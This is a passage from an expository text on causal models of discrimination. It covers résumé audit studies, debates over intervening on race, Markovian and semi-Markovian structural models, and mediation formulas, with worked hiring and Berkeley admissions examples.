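| Response rate, Black names | 6.45% | about 23% |
| Difference | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |

The smaller difference in the later study does not show that discrimination has declined, because the employers and jobs were different. The later study was large enough to compare companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Men and women received responses at about the same rate overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. These preferences roughly cancelled out across real companies, as the preferences for younger men and older women do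 within the invented start-up.

Both teams set the name on the application, N, while the qualifications w were whatever they had written on the résumé. They therefore estimated averages of

P(y | do(n1, w)) − P(y | do(n0, w))

which is a controlled direct effect. It holds the mediators at values that the researcher chooses, whereas the direct effect in the causal explanation formula lets them take the values they would have had under x0. A controlled direct effect belongs to the second layer of Pearl's hierarchy and requires no nested counterfactual. Holland's objection does not apply to it either, since anyone can change a name on a page. The size of the effect can depend on w. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé raised the response rate more for white names than for Black ones.

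These experiments make qualifications equal, so they exclude the indirect route. They cannot detect whether schools or earlier employers gave Black applicants fewer chances to build a good résumé, and they don't measure the effects of region or other common causes. They also stop at the first response, so they miss discrimination in interviews, pay and promotion. Nor do they cover jobs that employers fill through personal contacts.

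Kohler-Hausmann questions whether the résumés are equal even in the respects the researcher controls. Segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may value the same high-school diploma less when a Black applicant presents it. Names can also trigger beliefs about social class, and the researcher has to decide whether to remove the effect of those beliefs or treat them as part of the perception of race.

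In their later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their objection to Greiner and Rubin's proposal, arguing that perceiving someone's social category is often inseparable from perceiving their other features. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes with warts and a pointed hat and sometimes without. Those who see the hat perceive a witch casting a spell, rather than a witch and, separately, a moving stick. Psychological evidence is consistent with this argument. In experiments that Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard discussed in 1996, people were more likely to regard a push as violent if the person who pushed was Black. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found in 2011 that people more often categorised a face as white when the person wore high-status clothes.

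An analyst could represent part of this with an arrow from perceived race to perceived qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still object that the diagram splits one perception into two. Either way, the name's effect on the response rate is a sound experimental result, and the dispute is about how much of that effect to call racial discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but for a different reason, namely that most people already believe employers should treat applicants with these particular credentials alike. The same design provides weaker evidence where people don't share such a belief. Suppose a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear, which can't be settled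 by matching the applicants more closely.

### Race at a higher level of description

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may consist partly of names and schooling but deny that this rules out causal models. The mistake, they argue, is to put race and its constituents into the same model. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model has variables for the exact shade, such as crimson or cyan, and a coarser model has only red and blue. Turning a red object blue always changes its shade, but it still makes sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red. Similarly, race belongs in a coarser model, and appearance, ancestry, names and social position belong in a detailed one. A rule called an alignment specifies which combinations of details count as which race. Autonomy then has to hold within each model but not between them.

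The two models must also be causally consistent, meaning that changing the details and then translating the result into the coarser model gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on race. This means all the ways of changing someone's race must have about the same effect on the outcome. If changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowered the response rate by 3 points, but changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowered it by 10, there would be no single number for the effect of race on hiring. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible alignment is even approximately consistent across settings. Under their reply, do(race) is therefore not guaranteed to have a definite effect, but part of a philosophical dispute becomes a question that researchers can investigate.

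Other parts of the dispute remain moral or legal. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer had fired a man for being gay. The Supreme Court's majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. An analyst who uses an alignment must state which features change along with sex, but the alignment cannot show which comparison is right.

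Mossé and colleagues also use alignments to interpret their opponents' position. One can ask whether an employer would have treated a woman better if she had been a man. One can also ask whether he would have done so if being a woman had involved different social norms. Answering the second question requires changing the alignment, and this question seems closer to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann care about. Mossé and colleagues argue that it is still a causal question.

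### Changing the background and keeping the equations

An intervention on X leaves everything before X as it was. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this is impossible for race, and compares intervening on race to asking how many people would have used the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had taken office in January 2017. For that to happen, earlier events such as the vote would have had to be different. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking, because it changes the past to fit a different present.

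Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers formalized backtracking in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2023). They leave every equation intact, including the one for X, and attribute the different value of X to different values u* of the exogenous variables. The analyst has to supply a distribution P(u* | u), which describes how likely each u* is given the actual values u. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst uses the facts of the case to update the distribution over u, restricts u* to values that produce the supposed value of X, and solves the original equations with u*.

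In the hiring example, a minority applicant from the poor region has U_X = 0.5, U_W = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.6. An intervention makes her a member of the majority without changing her region. Backtracking can instead change U_Z, so that her family lives in the prosperous region. People there belong to the majority if their U_X is below 0.7, so her U_X of 0.5 puts her in the majority.

| Version of the applicant | Region | Certificate | Threshold for an offer | Offer |
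|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, as she is | poor | no | 0.1 | no |
| Majority, by intervention | poor | yes | 0.5 | no |
| Majority, by backtracking through region | prosperous | yes | 0.7 | yes |

Backtracking preserves the historical links between ethnicity and region that an intervention breaks, but it does not separate the effects of ethnicity from the influence of common causes. A court that relied on the last row would blame the employer for where the applicant's family lived. Backtracking also does not help with the constitution objection, because ethnicity and the certificate still have separate equations.

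The result also depends on P(u* | u), which no experiment can determine. If the analyst considers a lower U_X more plausible than a different region, the applicant becomes a member of the majority in the poor region. She then gets no offer, just as under the intervention.

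## Markovian and semi-Markovian models

Two structural causal models can contain the same recorded variables and still differ in whether anything unrecorded influences several of them at once. Analysts distinguish two classes of model on this basis:

- A Markovian model is an acyclic structural causal model whose noise terms are mutually independent, so no two endogenous variables share a hidden cause.
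- A semi-Markovian model is an acyclic structural causal model whose noise terms may be dependent. One exogenous variable may also enter several equations.

The admissions model and the hiring example are Markovian because each equation has its own noise term and these terms are independent. If a talent for mathematics made applicants choose science and also impressed the committees, the admissions model would be semi-Markovian but not Markovian.

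The noise terms must be mutually independent. Taken literally, the definition from Bareinboim and colleagues requires only that each pair of noise terms be independent, which is slightly too weak. Suppose two fair coins determine A and B, and the noise for C is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Any two of the three variables are independent, but A and B together determine C even though no equation connects them, a dependence that mutually independent noise terms would rule out.

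Authors also disagree about what "semi-Markovian" covers. Bareinboim and colleagues use it for the wider class, so every Markovian model is also semi-Markovian. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls a model Markovian if its exogenous variables are independent and semi-Markovian "otherwise", so the two classes do not overlap. Bareinboim also co-authored *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues), which uses the narrower sense and calls a diagram semi-Markovian only if it shows a hidden common cause.

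Jin Tian and Pearl have used two narrower definitions of a semi-Markovian model. *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects* (2002) requires that no hidden variable is an effect of a recorded one. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) also requires each hidden variable to have no causes and exactly two recorded children. The wider definition in the list above has the practical advantage that whatever holds for all semi-Markovian models also holds for Markovian ones.

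### Bidirected edges

The two-headed arrow in a causal diagram is also called a bidirected edge and written X ↔ Y. The smallest example, X ↔ Y with no other variables or arrows, describes the sum and the difference of the two dice, because both dice appear in both equations. Two variables can also have both an arrow and a bidirected edge between them, as ethnicity and pay may if a model leaves out region.

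Leaving out an edge is a strong assumption, just as leaving out an arrow is. A Markovian model of n variables assumes that none of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has a hidden common cause. That is three assumptions for gender, department and admission, six for the hiring example and 45 for a study with ten variables.

Most authors read a bidirected edge as a hidden common cause, but *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) defines a model for diagrams with these edges that does not assume any particular hidden variable. Noise terms can also become dependent because of how people enter the data. For example, if a college admits strong students and strong athletes, academic and athletic talent can become dependent among those admitted, so a model that is Markovian for all applicants may not be Markovian for admitted students.

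### The choice of variables

Whether a model is Markovian depends on which variables the analyst includes. To leave a variable out, the analyst substitutes its equation into every equation that uses it. Leaving region out of the hiring example gives

- X ← 1 if U_X < 0.3 + 0.4·[U_Z < 0.5], otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.3W + 0.2·[U_Z < 0.5], otherwise 0

where the square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 if it is false. U_Z now enters the equations for both ethnicity and job offers, so the diagram gains the edge X ↔ Y and the model is no longer Markovian. Nothing about the labour market has changed. Putting region back among the endogenous variables makes the model Markovian again.

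Leaving out the vocational certificate instead keeps the remaining noise terms independent, because its noise U_W moves into the equation for offers and appears nowhere else. The arrow from ethnicity to offers then represents both the path through the certificate and the employers' treatment of ethnicity. If the certificate also affected another variable in the model, such as membership of a trade association, U_W would enter two equations, and leaving the certificate out would create a hidden common cause.

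The choice can reverse a study's conclusion. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard fairness model twice to gender and income in the same census data.

| Confounders | Mediators | Gap in low income between women and men | Causal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Weekly hours | about 19 points | mostly direct, about 16 points |
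| Relationship, native country | Weekly hours, occupation | about 17 points | total effect of about half a point |

If relationship is a common cause of gender and income, the analysis in the upper row omits it and so violates the model's assumption that the protected attribute and the outcome have no hidden common causes. But relationship is a poor candidate for a confounder, because its categories include "husband" and "wife", so a person's gender partly determines its value. If relationship is instead an effect of gender, the analysis in the lower row counts an effect of gender as spurious. The software accepted both analyses, although at least one rests on a false assumption.

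### Latent projection

An analyst often suspects a whole network of hidden variables. Latent projection, which Thomas Verma introduced, reduces such a network to a diagram of the recorded variables alone. In the version that Tian and Pearl give, the analyst

1. keeps the recorded variables and the arrows between them,
2. adds an arrow from A to B if a chain of arrows leads from A to B through hidden variables only,
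3. adds A ↔ B if chains of arrows lead from some hidden variable to both A and B, again through hidden variables only.

Suppose gender affects how well schools prepare an applicant in mathematics. Preparation affects the applicant's confidence and choice of department, and committees respond to department and confidence but not to gender. The records contain only gender X, department D and admission Y. The projection onto these variables keeps the arrow D → Y. It adds X → D because gender affects department through preparation, and X → Y because gender affects admission through preparation and confidence. It also adds D ↔ Y because preparation is an unrecorded common cause of department and admission.

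The projection therefore contains a direct arrow from gender to admission even though these committees ignore gender. An arrow is direct only relative to the recorded variables. An analyst who found a direct effect in these records could not tell whether it came from the committees or from the schools.

Verma showed that a diagram and its projection imply the same conditional independences among the recorded variables, but the projection still loses information. Suppose one hidden coin determines three variables A, B and C, so that they are always equal. The projection has a bidirected edge between each pair, and so does the projection of a model with three independent hidden causes, each affecting one pair. Those three causes could not make the variables always equal unless the variables were constant. A could always equal B only if it depended on nothing but the cause they share, and it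 could always equal C only if it depended on nothing but a different, independent cause, so A could not vary. Limiting each hidden variable to two children, as Tian and Pearl do, is convenient for deriving independences but excludes some possible data.

### The causal Markov theorem

Markovian models owe their name to a property that Pearl and Verma proved in 1991. In an acyclic model with mutually independent noise terms, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The proof takes three steps:

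1. Because the model is acyclic, an analyst can solve the equations in order. Each variable then depends only on its own noise and on the noise of its ancestors, the variables from which chains of arrows lead to it.
2. The noise U_i of a variable V_i can therefore influence only V_i and its descendants. The non-descendants of V_i, which include its parents, are functions of the other noise terms, and U_i is independent of all of those together.
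3. Once the parents have the values pa_i, the only thing in V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i) that can still vary is U_i. Learning the values of other non-descendants says nothing about U_i, so it says nothing more about V_i.

In the hiring example, the theorem implies that certificate and region are independent given ethnicity. Among majority applicants, 60% have the certificate in both the prosperous and the poor region. Without conditioning on ethnicity, certificate and region are associated, because the majority is more common in the prosperous region.

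An equivalent form of the result says that the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(v) = Π_i P(v_i | pa_i)

For the hiring example, the joint distribution is P(z)·P(x | z)·P(w | x)·P(y | x, w, z). Each factor describes one mechanism, so the effects of interventions are easy to compute in Markovian models.

The theorem can show that variables must be independent, but not that they must be dependent. Variables can also be independent in the data because effects cancel out, so independence does not prove that an arrow is missing.

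### Confounded components

With a hidden common cause, a variable's parents in the diagram are no longer enough to separate it from its non-descendants. Suppose gender X affects whether an applicant took advanced mathematics at school (S), S affects the choice of department D, and D affects admission Y. Hidden talent affects both S and Y, so the diagram is X → S → D → Y with the added edge S ↔ Y. Department is the only parent of admission, but among applicants to the same department, those who took advanced mathematics are more often talented and so are admitted more often.

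Tian and Pearl introduced confounded components, or c-components, to deal with this. Two variables belong to the same c-component if a path of only bidirected edges connects them. Here the components are {X}, {D} and {S, Y}. In a chain A → B → C → D → E with the bidirected edges A ↔ C, C ↔ E and B ↔ D, the components are {A, C, E} and {B, D}. A and E are connected through C, although they have no hidden cause in common. In a Markovian model, every variable is its own component.

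To make a variable independent of the remaining earlier variables, the analyst has to condition on its parents, the earlier variables in its component and the parents of those variables. For admission in the school example, these are department, school mathematics and gender, which leaves no earlier variable for admission to be independent of. Department shares no hidden cause with any other variable, so conditioning on its parent, school mathematics, is enough to make it independent of gender.

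The joint distribution still splits into factors, but with one for each component instead of one for each variable. In the school example, the factors are P(x), P(d | s) and P(s | x)·P(y | x, s, d). Tian and Pearl proved that an analyst can always calculate them from the recorded data, and methods for computing effects despite hidden causes use these factors.

### Does the condition hold in the real world?

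People dispute whether real noise terms are independent once a model includes every common cause, though nobody disputes the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views. Pearl believes that large-scale systems are deterministic and that noise represents only what the analyst left out, so adding enough variables should make the remaining noise independent. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat the condition as an empirical assumption that holds for well-chosen variables. They argue that a great many systems satisfy it and that randomised experiments rely on it.

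The argument from experiments applies to studies of hiring. When researchers assign names to résumés at random, the name has no causes in the model. If names had no effect on employers' responses, the Markov condition would make name and response independent, so an association beyond chance shows an effect. Anyone who rejects the condition altogether needs another reason to trust this inference. However, the argument supports the condition only where a variable is set by a random process such as a coin toss. It gives no reason to think that the noise behind department choice is independent of the noise behind admission.

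Nancy Cartwright argues that the causal Markov condition need not hold for indeterministic systems, in which a cause fixes only the probabilities of its effects. A standard illustration is a factory process that produces a chemical 80% of the time, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. If the chemical and the pollutant were independent given that the process ran, as the condition requires, the probability of getting both would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The actual probability is 0.8, and there is no further cause to add to the model.

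Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the condition even for indeterministic systems, tying it to modularity, the autonomy requirement in Pearl's definition. If the chemical and the pollutant had separate mechanisms, chance variation in one would act like a small intervention on it and leave the other unchanged. In the factory, nothing can vary one without the other, so they share a single mechanism, and two separate equations misrepresent it.

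This defence works for the factory, but it makes the condition depend on how well the analyst has separated the mechanisms. For example, one committee vote might decide both admission and a scholarship. If the analyst gives each outcome its own equation, the equations have to share noise, and no amount of extra data on applicants would make the model Markovian. Pearl's formalism can represent this case as a semi-Markovian model, but his expectation that adding variables will eventually remove the dependence fails.

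The encyclopedia also describes more ordinary failures. If the analyst records region only as prosperous or poor, but wages and ethnic mix vary from town to town, ethnicity still carries information about the town and so about pay. Variables can also overlap. An academic score and a personal score that both include the interview mark will be associated, although neither affects the other. In quantum physics, measurements on two distant particles can be perfectly correlated without any local common cause to explain it.

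### When data can test the assumption

For gender, department and admission, with an arrow between every pair, the product formula is

P(x, d, y) = P(x)·P(d | x)·P(y | x, d)

The chain rule of probability holds for any distribution, so an analyst can build a Markovian model for any table of gender, department and admission decision. For the Berkeley data, the model would draw each applicant's gender, and then a department given that gender, in the recorded proportions. It would admit a woman in department A if an independent uniform noise term U_Y is below 0.82 and a man if it is below 0.62, with similar thresholds for the other departments. This model would match the table even if a hidden talent had influenced both the choice of department and the decisions, so no observational data on these three variables can refute the assumption that the noise terms are independent.

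An experiment could refute the Markovian model. If the university assigned applicants to departments at random, the model would predict that each department's admission rates for men and for women stay the same as before. If the committees kept to their old standards, a clear change in either rate would show that something unrecorded affects both choice of department and admission.

Observational data can contradict a diagram with missing arrows, as the Berkeley figures contradict X → D → Y, but analysts cannot tell from the data which assumption is wrong. A diagram that passes an independence test can still be wrong. A → B ← C and A ↔ B ↔ C both imply that A and C are independent, and neither implies any other independence, so no independence test can distinguish the first, which has no hidden causes, from the second, which has two.

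Testing every implied independence quickly becomes impractical. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a diagram with seven recorded variables and two hidden common causes implies 753 conditional independences, but testing five is enough because the others follow from them. Their algorithm lists a sufficient set of independences to test for any diagram with hidden common causes, although the list can be very long if many variables belong to one c-component.

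Hidden causes can also leave traces that are not independences. Verma and Pearl discovered one in 1990, and Tian and Pearl developed a systematic way to find others. Their example has the same structure as the diagram X → S → D → Y with S ↔ Y. If gender has no direct effect on admission, the quantity

Σ_s P(y | x, s, d)·P(s | x)

must be the same for men and women in each department. To see this with invented numbers, suppose half of all applicants are talented, and science departments admit 80% of the talented and 40% of the others, whatever their gender. Talented men take advanced mathematics with probability 0.8 and other men with probability 0.4. For women the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2.

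| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took advanced mathematics | 60% | 40% |
| Admission rate in science, with advanced mathematics | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Admission rate in science, without it | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Average of the two rates, weighted by the shares | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Women do better in both comparisons because, within each option, a larger share of the women are talented. The weighted averages are equal, as the formula requires. If the committees added 5 percentage points to every man's chance of admission, the averages would be 65% for men and 60% for women. An analyst could therefore detect direct discrimination without measuring talent. But the test depends on there being no arrow from school mathematics to admission. If committees also looked at school subjects, the averages could differ without any direct discrimination.

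### Models with cycles

Both definitions require an acyclic model because the proof of the Markov theorem depends on it. If pay affects effort and effort affects pay, each is both a parent and a descendant of the other. The noise in the equation for pay then influences effort, so it is no longer independent of the parents of pay, and the second step of the proof fails even if all the noise terms are independent. Forré and Mooij prove a Markov property for models with sufficiently weak cycles, using a stricter rule for reading independences off the diagram. This rule yields fewer independences than the acyclic one, so there are fewer ways to test a cyclic model against data.

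## What can be computed when the noise terms are independent

An analyst who has the diagram of a Markovian model and data on all its variables can calculate the effect of any intervention without running an experiment. The analyst can also calculate direct and indirect effects, but those calculations rely on an assumption that no experiment on the protected attribute could confirm.

### Removing one factor

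In a Markovian model, the intervention do(x) removes the factor for X from the product formula for the joint distribution and sets X to x in all the others:

P(v | do(x)) = Π P(v_i | pa_i), over every V_i except X, with X = x

This formula is the truncated factorization. Pearl derives it from the causal Markov theorem:

1. The submodel M_x keeps the noise terms and their distribution, so it is Markovian too. Its distribution is therefore also a product with one factor for each variable.
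2. For any variable other than X, the factor P(v_i | pa_i) is the probability that f_i(pa_i, U_i) equals v_i. The intervention changes neither the function nor the distribution of the noise, so the factor stays the same.
3. X always equals x in the submodel, so its factor is 1.

The second step requires independent noise. If U_i were related to the parents of V_i, the observed P(v_i | pa_i) would partly reflect the information that the parents' values carry about U_i. Those values would no longer carry that information if they were set by intervention.

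In the hiring example, the formula gives P(z, w, y | do(x)) = P(z)·P(w | x)·P(y | x, w, z). It omits the factor P(x | z), which describes how ethnicity depends on region. The analyst can estimate the other three factors from ordinary records if the relevant combinations of values occur in them. If no members of the majority lived in the poor region, the analyst could not learn from the records how employers would treat them there.

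The formula is older than Pearl's notation. Wang and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by the epidemiologist James Robins, who called it the g-computation algorithm formula.

### Adjusting for the parents

To find the effect of X on Y alone, the analyst divides the original product by P(x | pa_X) and adds up over the remaining variables. The result needs data only on X, Y and the parents of X:

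P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa_X)·P(pa_X), over all values pa_X

The only parent of ethnicity in the hiring example is region, so data on certificates are unnecessary for the total effect:

| Region | Offer rate, majority | Offer rate, minority | Share of all applicants | Share of the majority | Share of the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | 0.58 | 0.42 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Poor | 0.38 | 0.22 | 50% | 30% | 70% |

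Weighting each group's rates by the share of that group living in each area gives the observed rates, 0.52 and 0.28. Weighting them by the share of all applicants living in each area gives the interventional rates, 0.48 and 0.32, so the total effect is 0.16.

Adjustment can also reveal an effect when overall rates are equal. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe a hypothetical program that decides which teachers to fire and is suspected of penalising those whose classes start the year at a low level. In high-income neighbourhoods, it fires 25% of teachers with these weak classes and 6.75% of those with strong ones. In low-income neighbourhoods, it fires 1% and 2% respectively. Because 80% of weak classes are in low-income neighbourhoods and 80% of strong classes are in high-income ones, the overall firing rate is 5.8%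 for both groups of teachers. Half of all classes are in each kind of neighbourhood, so adjusting for neighbourhood gives firing rates of 13% for teachers with weak classes and about 4.4% for those with strong ones.

If X has no parents, there is nothing to adjust for, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) conclude in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* that the total effect then equals the gap. They count every effect of the protected attribute as discriminatory, so for them the gap is an exact measure of discrimination. This conclusion depends on the diagram being correct. In the hiring example, leaving region out of the diagram would give a total effect of 0.24 instead of 0.16.

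### The mediation formula

Direct and indirect effects require a nested rate, such as the admission rate of women if committees treated them as men but they kept the departments they chose as women. In the admissions model this is P(Y_{x1, D_x0} = 1), and the analyst can reduce it to observed rates in three steps:

1. Split the rate by department: Σ_d P(Y_{x1,d} = 1 and D_x0 = d). This follows from the definition of the nested counterfactual.
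2. Replace the joint probability by a product: Σ_d P(Y_{x1,d} = 1)·P(D_x0 = d). **This step uses cross-world independence.** It assumes that whether an applicant would get into department d as a man is independent of the department the same applicant would choose as a woman.
3. Replace the interventional probabilities by observed ones: Σ_d P(y | x1, d)·P(d | x0).

In a Markovian model, the second step is valid because Y_{x1,d} depends only on U_Y and D_x0 only on U_D, and these are independent. Subtracting the women's actual rate gives the direct effect, and a similar argument gives the indirect effect:

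- direct effect = Σ_d [P(y | x1, d) − P(y | x0, d)]·P(d | x0)
- indirect effect = Σ_d P(y | x0, d)·[P(d | x1) − P(d | x0)]

Pearl calls the expression for the indirect effect the mediation formula, and other authors also use the name for the nested rate. In the admissions model, science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments admit 10%, regardless of sex, so the direct effect is 0. Applicants would choose science 20 percentage points more often as men than as women, and the arts 20 points less often, so the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.14, which is the whole gap in admission rates between men and women.

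In the real figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, the direct effect depends on which sex's choice of departments the analyst uses when comparing admission rates. With the women's choice, the formula gives a direct effect close to zero. With the men's, it gives about −7 points, in favour of women, and attributes about 21 points to department choice. The results differ because department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's, received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's.

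Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, point out that opposite preferences in different departments can cancel out in the direct effect. In the near-zero figure, the higher admission rates for men in departments C and E roughly offset the higher rates for women elsewhere.

### A dependence that experiments miss

The assumption in the second step can fail without changing the admission rates. Suppose half of all applicants are assertive. Women choose science if they are assertive and the arts otherwise, while assertiveness does not affect men's choices. Science departments admit all assertive men and 60% of other men, but ignore assertiveness in women. Everything else is as in the admissions model.

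Science departments still admit 80% of men and 80% of women, and arts departments still admit 10% of each. An experiment that set gender, department or both would produce the same rates as before. But every woman who applies to science is assertive, so all of them would be admitted if committees treated them as men. The nested rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the direct effect is 0.10 rather than 0.

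This model is not Markovian, because assertiveness enters the equations for both department and admission. But it satisfies a weaker condition, which requires independence only between potential responses under the same intervention. Among men, choice of department is independent of how committees judge men, and the same holds for women. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) compares these single-world models with Pearl's, which the literature calls the nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors, or NPSEM-IE.

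Under the single-world condition, an analyst who knows only the rates can still put limits on the nested rate. Half of the applicants would choose science as women, and science departments would admit 80% of applicants as men. These two groups must share at least 30% of all applicants and can share at most 50%. Half would choose the arts as women, and arts departments would admit 10% as men, so those groups share between 0 and 10%. The nested rate therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Subtracting the women's rate of 0.45 leaves a direct effect anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15. (If the analyst also assumes that committees ignore gender, the direct effect is zero, but then the assumption has answered the question.)

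Other quantities do not depend on cross-world independence. In the hiring example:

| Rate | Formula | Value | Needs cross-world independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, as majority | Σ_z P(y \| x1, z)·P(z) | 0.48 | no |
| Minority applicants, as majority | Σ_z P(y \| x1, z)·P(z \| x0) | 0.44 | no |
| Minority applicants, if employers treated them as majority | Σ_{z,w} P(y \| x1, w, z)·P(w \| x0, z)·P(z \| x0) | 0.38 | yes |

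The single-world condition is therefore enough to compute the spurious part of the gap, 0.52 − 0.44 = 0.08. It is also enough to compute the remaining 0.16 as a total, but not to divide that total into a direct part of 0.10 and an indirect part of 0.06.

### Whether analysts may assume independent noise

Richardson, Robins and Linbo Wang argue that independent noise is a far stronger assumption than it looks. With three yes-or-no variables, such as gender, department and admission, each unit has one gender, a choice of department under each gender, and an admission result under each of the four combinations of gender and department. The joint distribution of these seven values has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free parameters. The usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding between department and admission reduces this to 123, while independent noise reduces it to 19. Wang and colleagues stress that the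 104 additional constraints are unnecessary for calculating the average effect of department on admission. Most of these constraints concern conflicting interventions, so a researcher could not test them even by randomising every variable. Wang and colleagues also find it inconsistent that many statisticians regard the absence of confounding as an extremely strong assumption but routinely accept independent noise.

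Pearl's defence is that people can judge whether two mechanisms share a cause, whereas assumptions about potential responses "cannot be comprehended or ascertained by ordinary mortals". An analyst should therefore, on his view, ask whether anything unrecorded influences both department choice and admission. The assertiveness example partly supports him. Someone who asked that question might well think of assertiveness and decide against a Markovian model, even though the admission rates alone would show no problem. The dependence also stays invisible only in an unusual case, where a trait affects only women's choices and only men's chances of admission.

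But the pattern is not absurd where social norms differ by gender, and an analyst who fails to think of the trait cannot detect the omission from the data. Pearl's question is a good way to judge the assumption, but a negative answer is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of admissions. Anyone who reports a direct effect should therefore explain why they believe no such trait exists.

Pearl imagines a different kind of experiment, in which female applicants keep their choice of department but state on the form that they are men. If committees learn an applicant's gender only from the form, this measures the nested rate directly, which would be 45% in the original model and 55% in the one with assertiveness. Robins and Richardson generalised the idea by splitting the cause into components that a researcher could set separately. Here, the components would be the gender on the form and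 the gender that shaped the applicant's choices. This removes the need for cross-world assumptions, but the two components have to be separable. An interview or a reference letter that reveals the applicant's gender would spoil the experiment.

### Paths that share a mediator

Some effects cannot be computed even if all the noise terms are independent. Suppose gender affects admission only through whether an applicant took advanced mathematics at school, S, which 60% of men and 40% of women did. Of those who took it, 80% choose science, compared with 20% of the others. Science departments admit 60% of applicants with advanced mathematics, and all other applicants have a 10% chance of admission. The overall admission rates are 34% for men and 26% for women.

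An analyst might accept differences that arise because mathematics affects department choice, but object to committees considering mathematics directly. To measure the effect along the accepted path, the analyst uses each woman's actual mathematics in the equation for admission and the mathematics she would have had as a man in the equation for department choice. The analyst therefore needs to know how many women with advanced mathematics would also have taken it as men. A woman's actual and hypothetical mathematics both depend on the same noise term, U_S, so the independence of U_S from the other noise terms does not determine this number.

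If all of these women would also have taken it as men, the effect is zero, because they would choose departments as before and the other women would gain nothing by moving to science. If none of them would have taken it as men, the share of them choosing science would fall from 80% to 20%, and the admission rate for women would fall from 26% to 14%. Both extremes fit the same data, so the effect is somewhere between 0 and −12 points.

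Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl analysed this problem in 2005. They called a variable like S a recanting witness because it has one value on one path and another value on the other, like a witness who retracts an earlier account. They proved that in a Markovian model, the effect along a chosen set of paths can be calculated from data exactly when there is no recanting witness. If the analyst judged both paths fair or both unfair, S would need only one value at a time and the problem would not arise.

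### One applicant's counterfactual

Counterfactual fairness has the same difficulty because it starts from a person's recorded mediators and asks how they would have changed. For example, a minority applicant from the poor region without a vocational certificate has a 0.1 chance of an offer. As a member of the majority, this applicant would have a chance of 0.2 without a certificate and 0.5 with one. In the data, 40% of the minority and 60% of the majority have certificates. But among minority applicants without one, the share who would have had one as members of the majority could be anywhere from a third to 100%. The counterfactual chance of an offer is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5.

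In this example, every possible answer violates counterfactual fairness. In other examples, the data may not be enough to determine whether there is a violation. Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu examined such cases in a 2019 paper on counterfactual fairness.

A statistical test that finds no effect of gender within departments also can't settle whether gender changed individual applicants' results. For a Markovian model of Berkeley, Bhadane and colleagues prove that no test on admissions data can distinguish a university where gender changes no applicant's result within any department from one where it changes some applicants' results but no department's admission rate.

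### What stronger equations add

Monotonicity is often enough to determine these quantities. If nobody would lose a certificate by belonging to the majority, then exactly a third of the minority applicants without one would have had one had they belonged to the majority, and the counterfactual chance of an offer is 0.3. If every woman who took advanced mathematics would also have taken it as a man, the effect through department choice is zero.

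Analysts often assume that the noise in numerical variables is additive, meaning that each variable equals a function of its parents plus its noise term. Suppose test scores average 60 for women and 65 for men. Under additive noise, a woman who scored 80 has a noise value of 20, so she would have scored 85 as a man. The analyst can calculate such a counterfactual for every individual.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, warns that even experts can overlook how strong an assumption such an equation makes. It implies that a single noise value fixes a person's score under every value of X. A person's two potential scores could instead have a correlation ρ below 1. The woman's expected score as a man would then be 65 + 20ρ, which is 75 if ρ is 0.5. No experiment can determine ρ, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man.

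Data can contradict the assumption of additive noise in other ways, for example if scores vary more among men than among women. The assumption can also help establish which way an arrow points, because a relationship with additive noise in one direction rarely has that form in the other. However, Wang and colleagues caution that nonlinear models generally lose the additive form when an intermediate variable is missing from the data. Since some intermediate step is nearly always missing, they suggest treating these models as approximations.

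### Counterfactual fairness and equal rates

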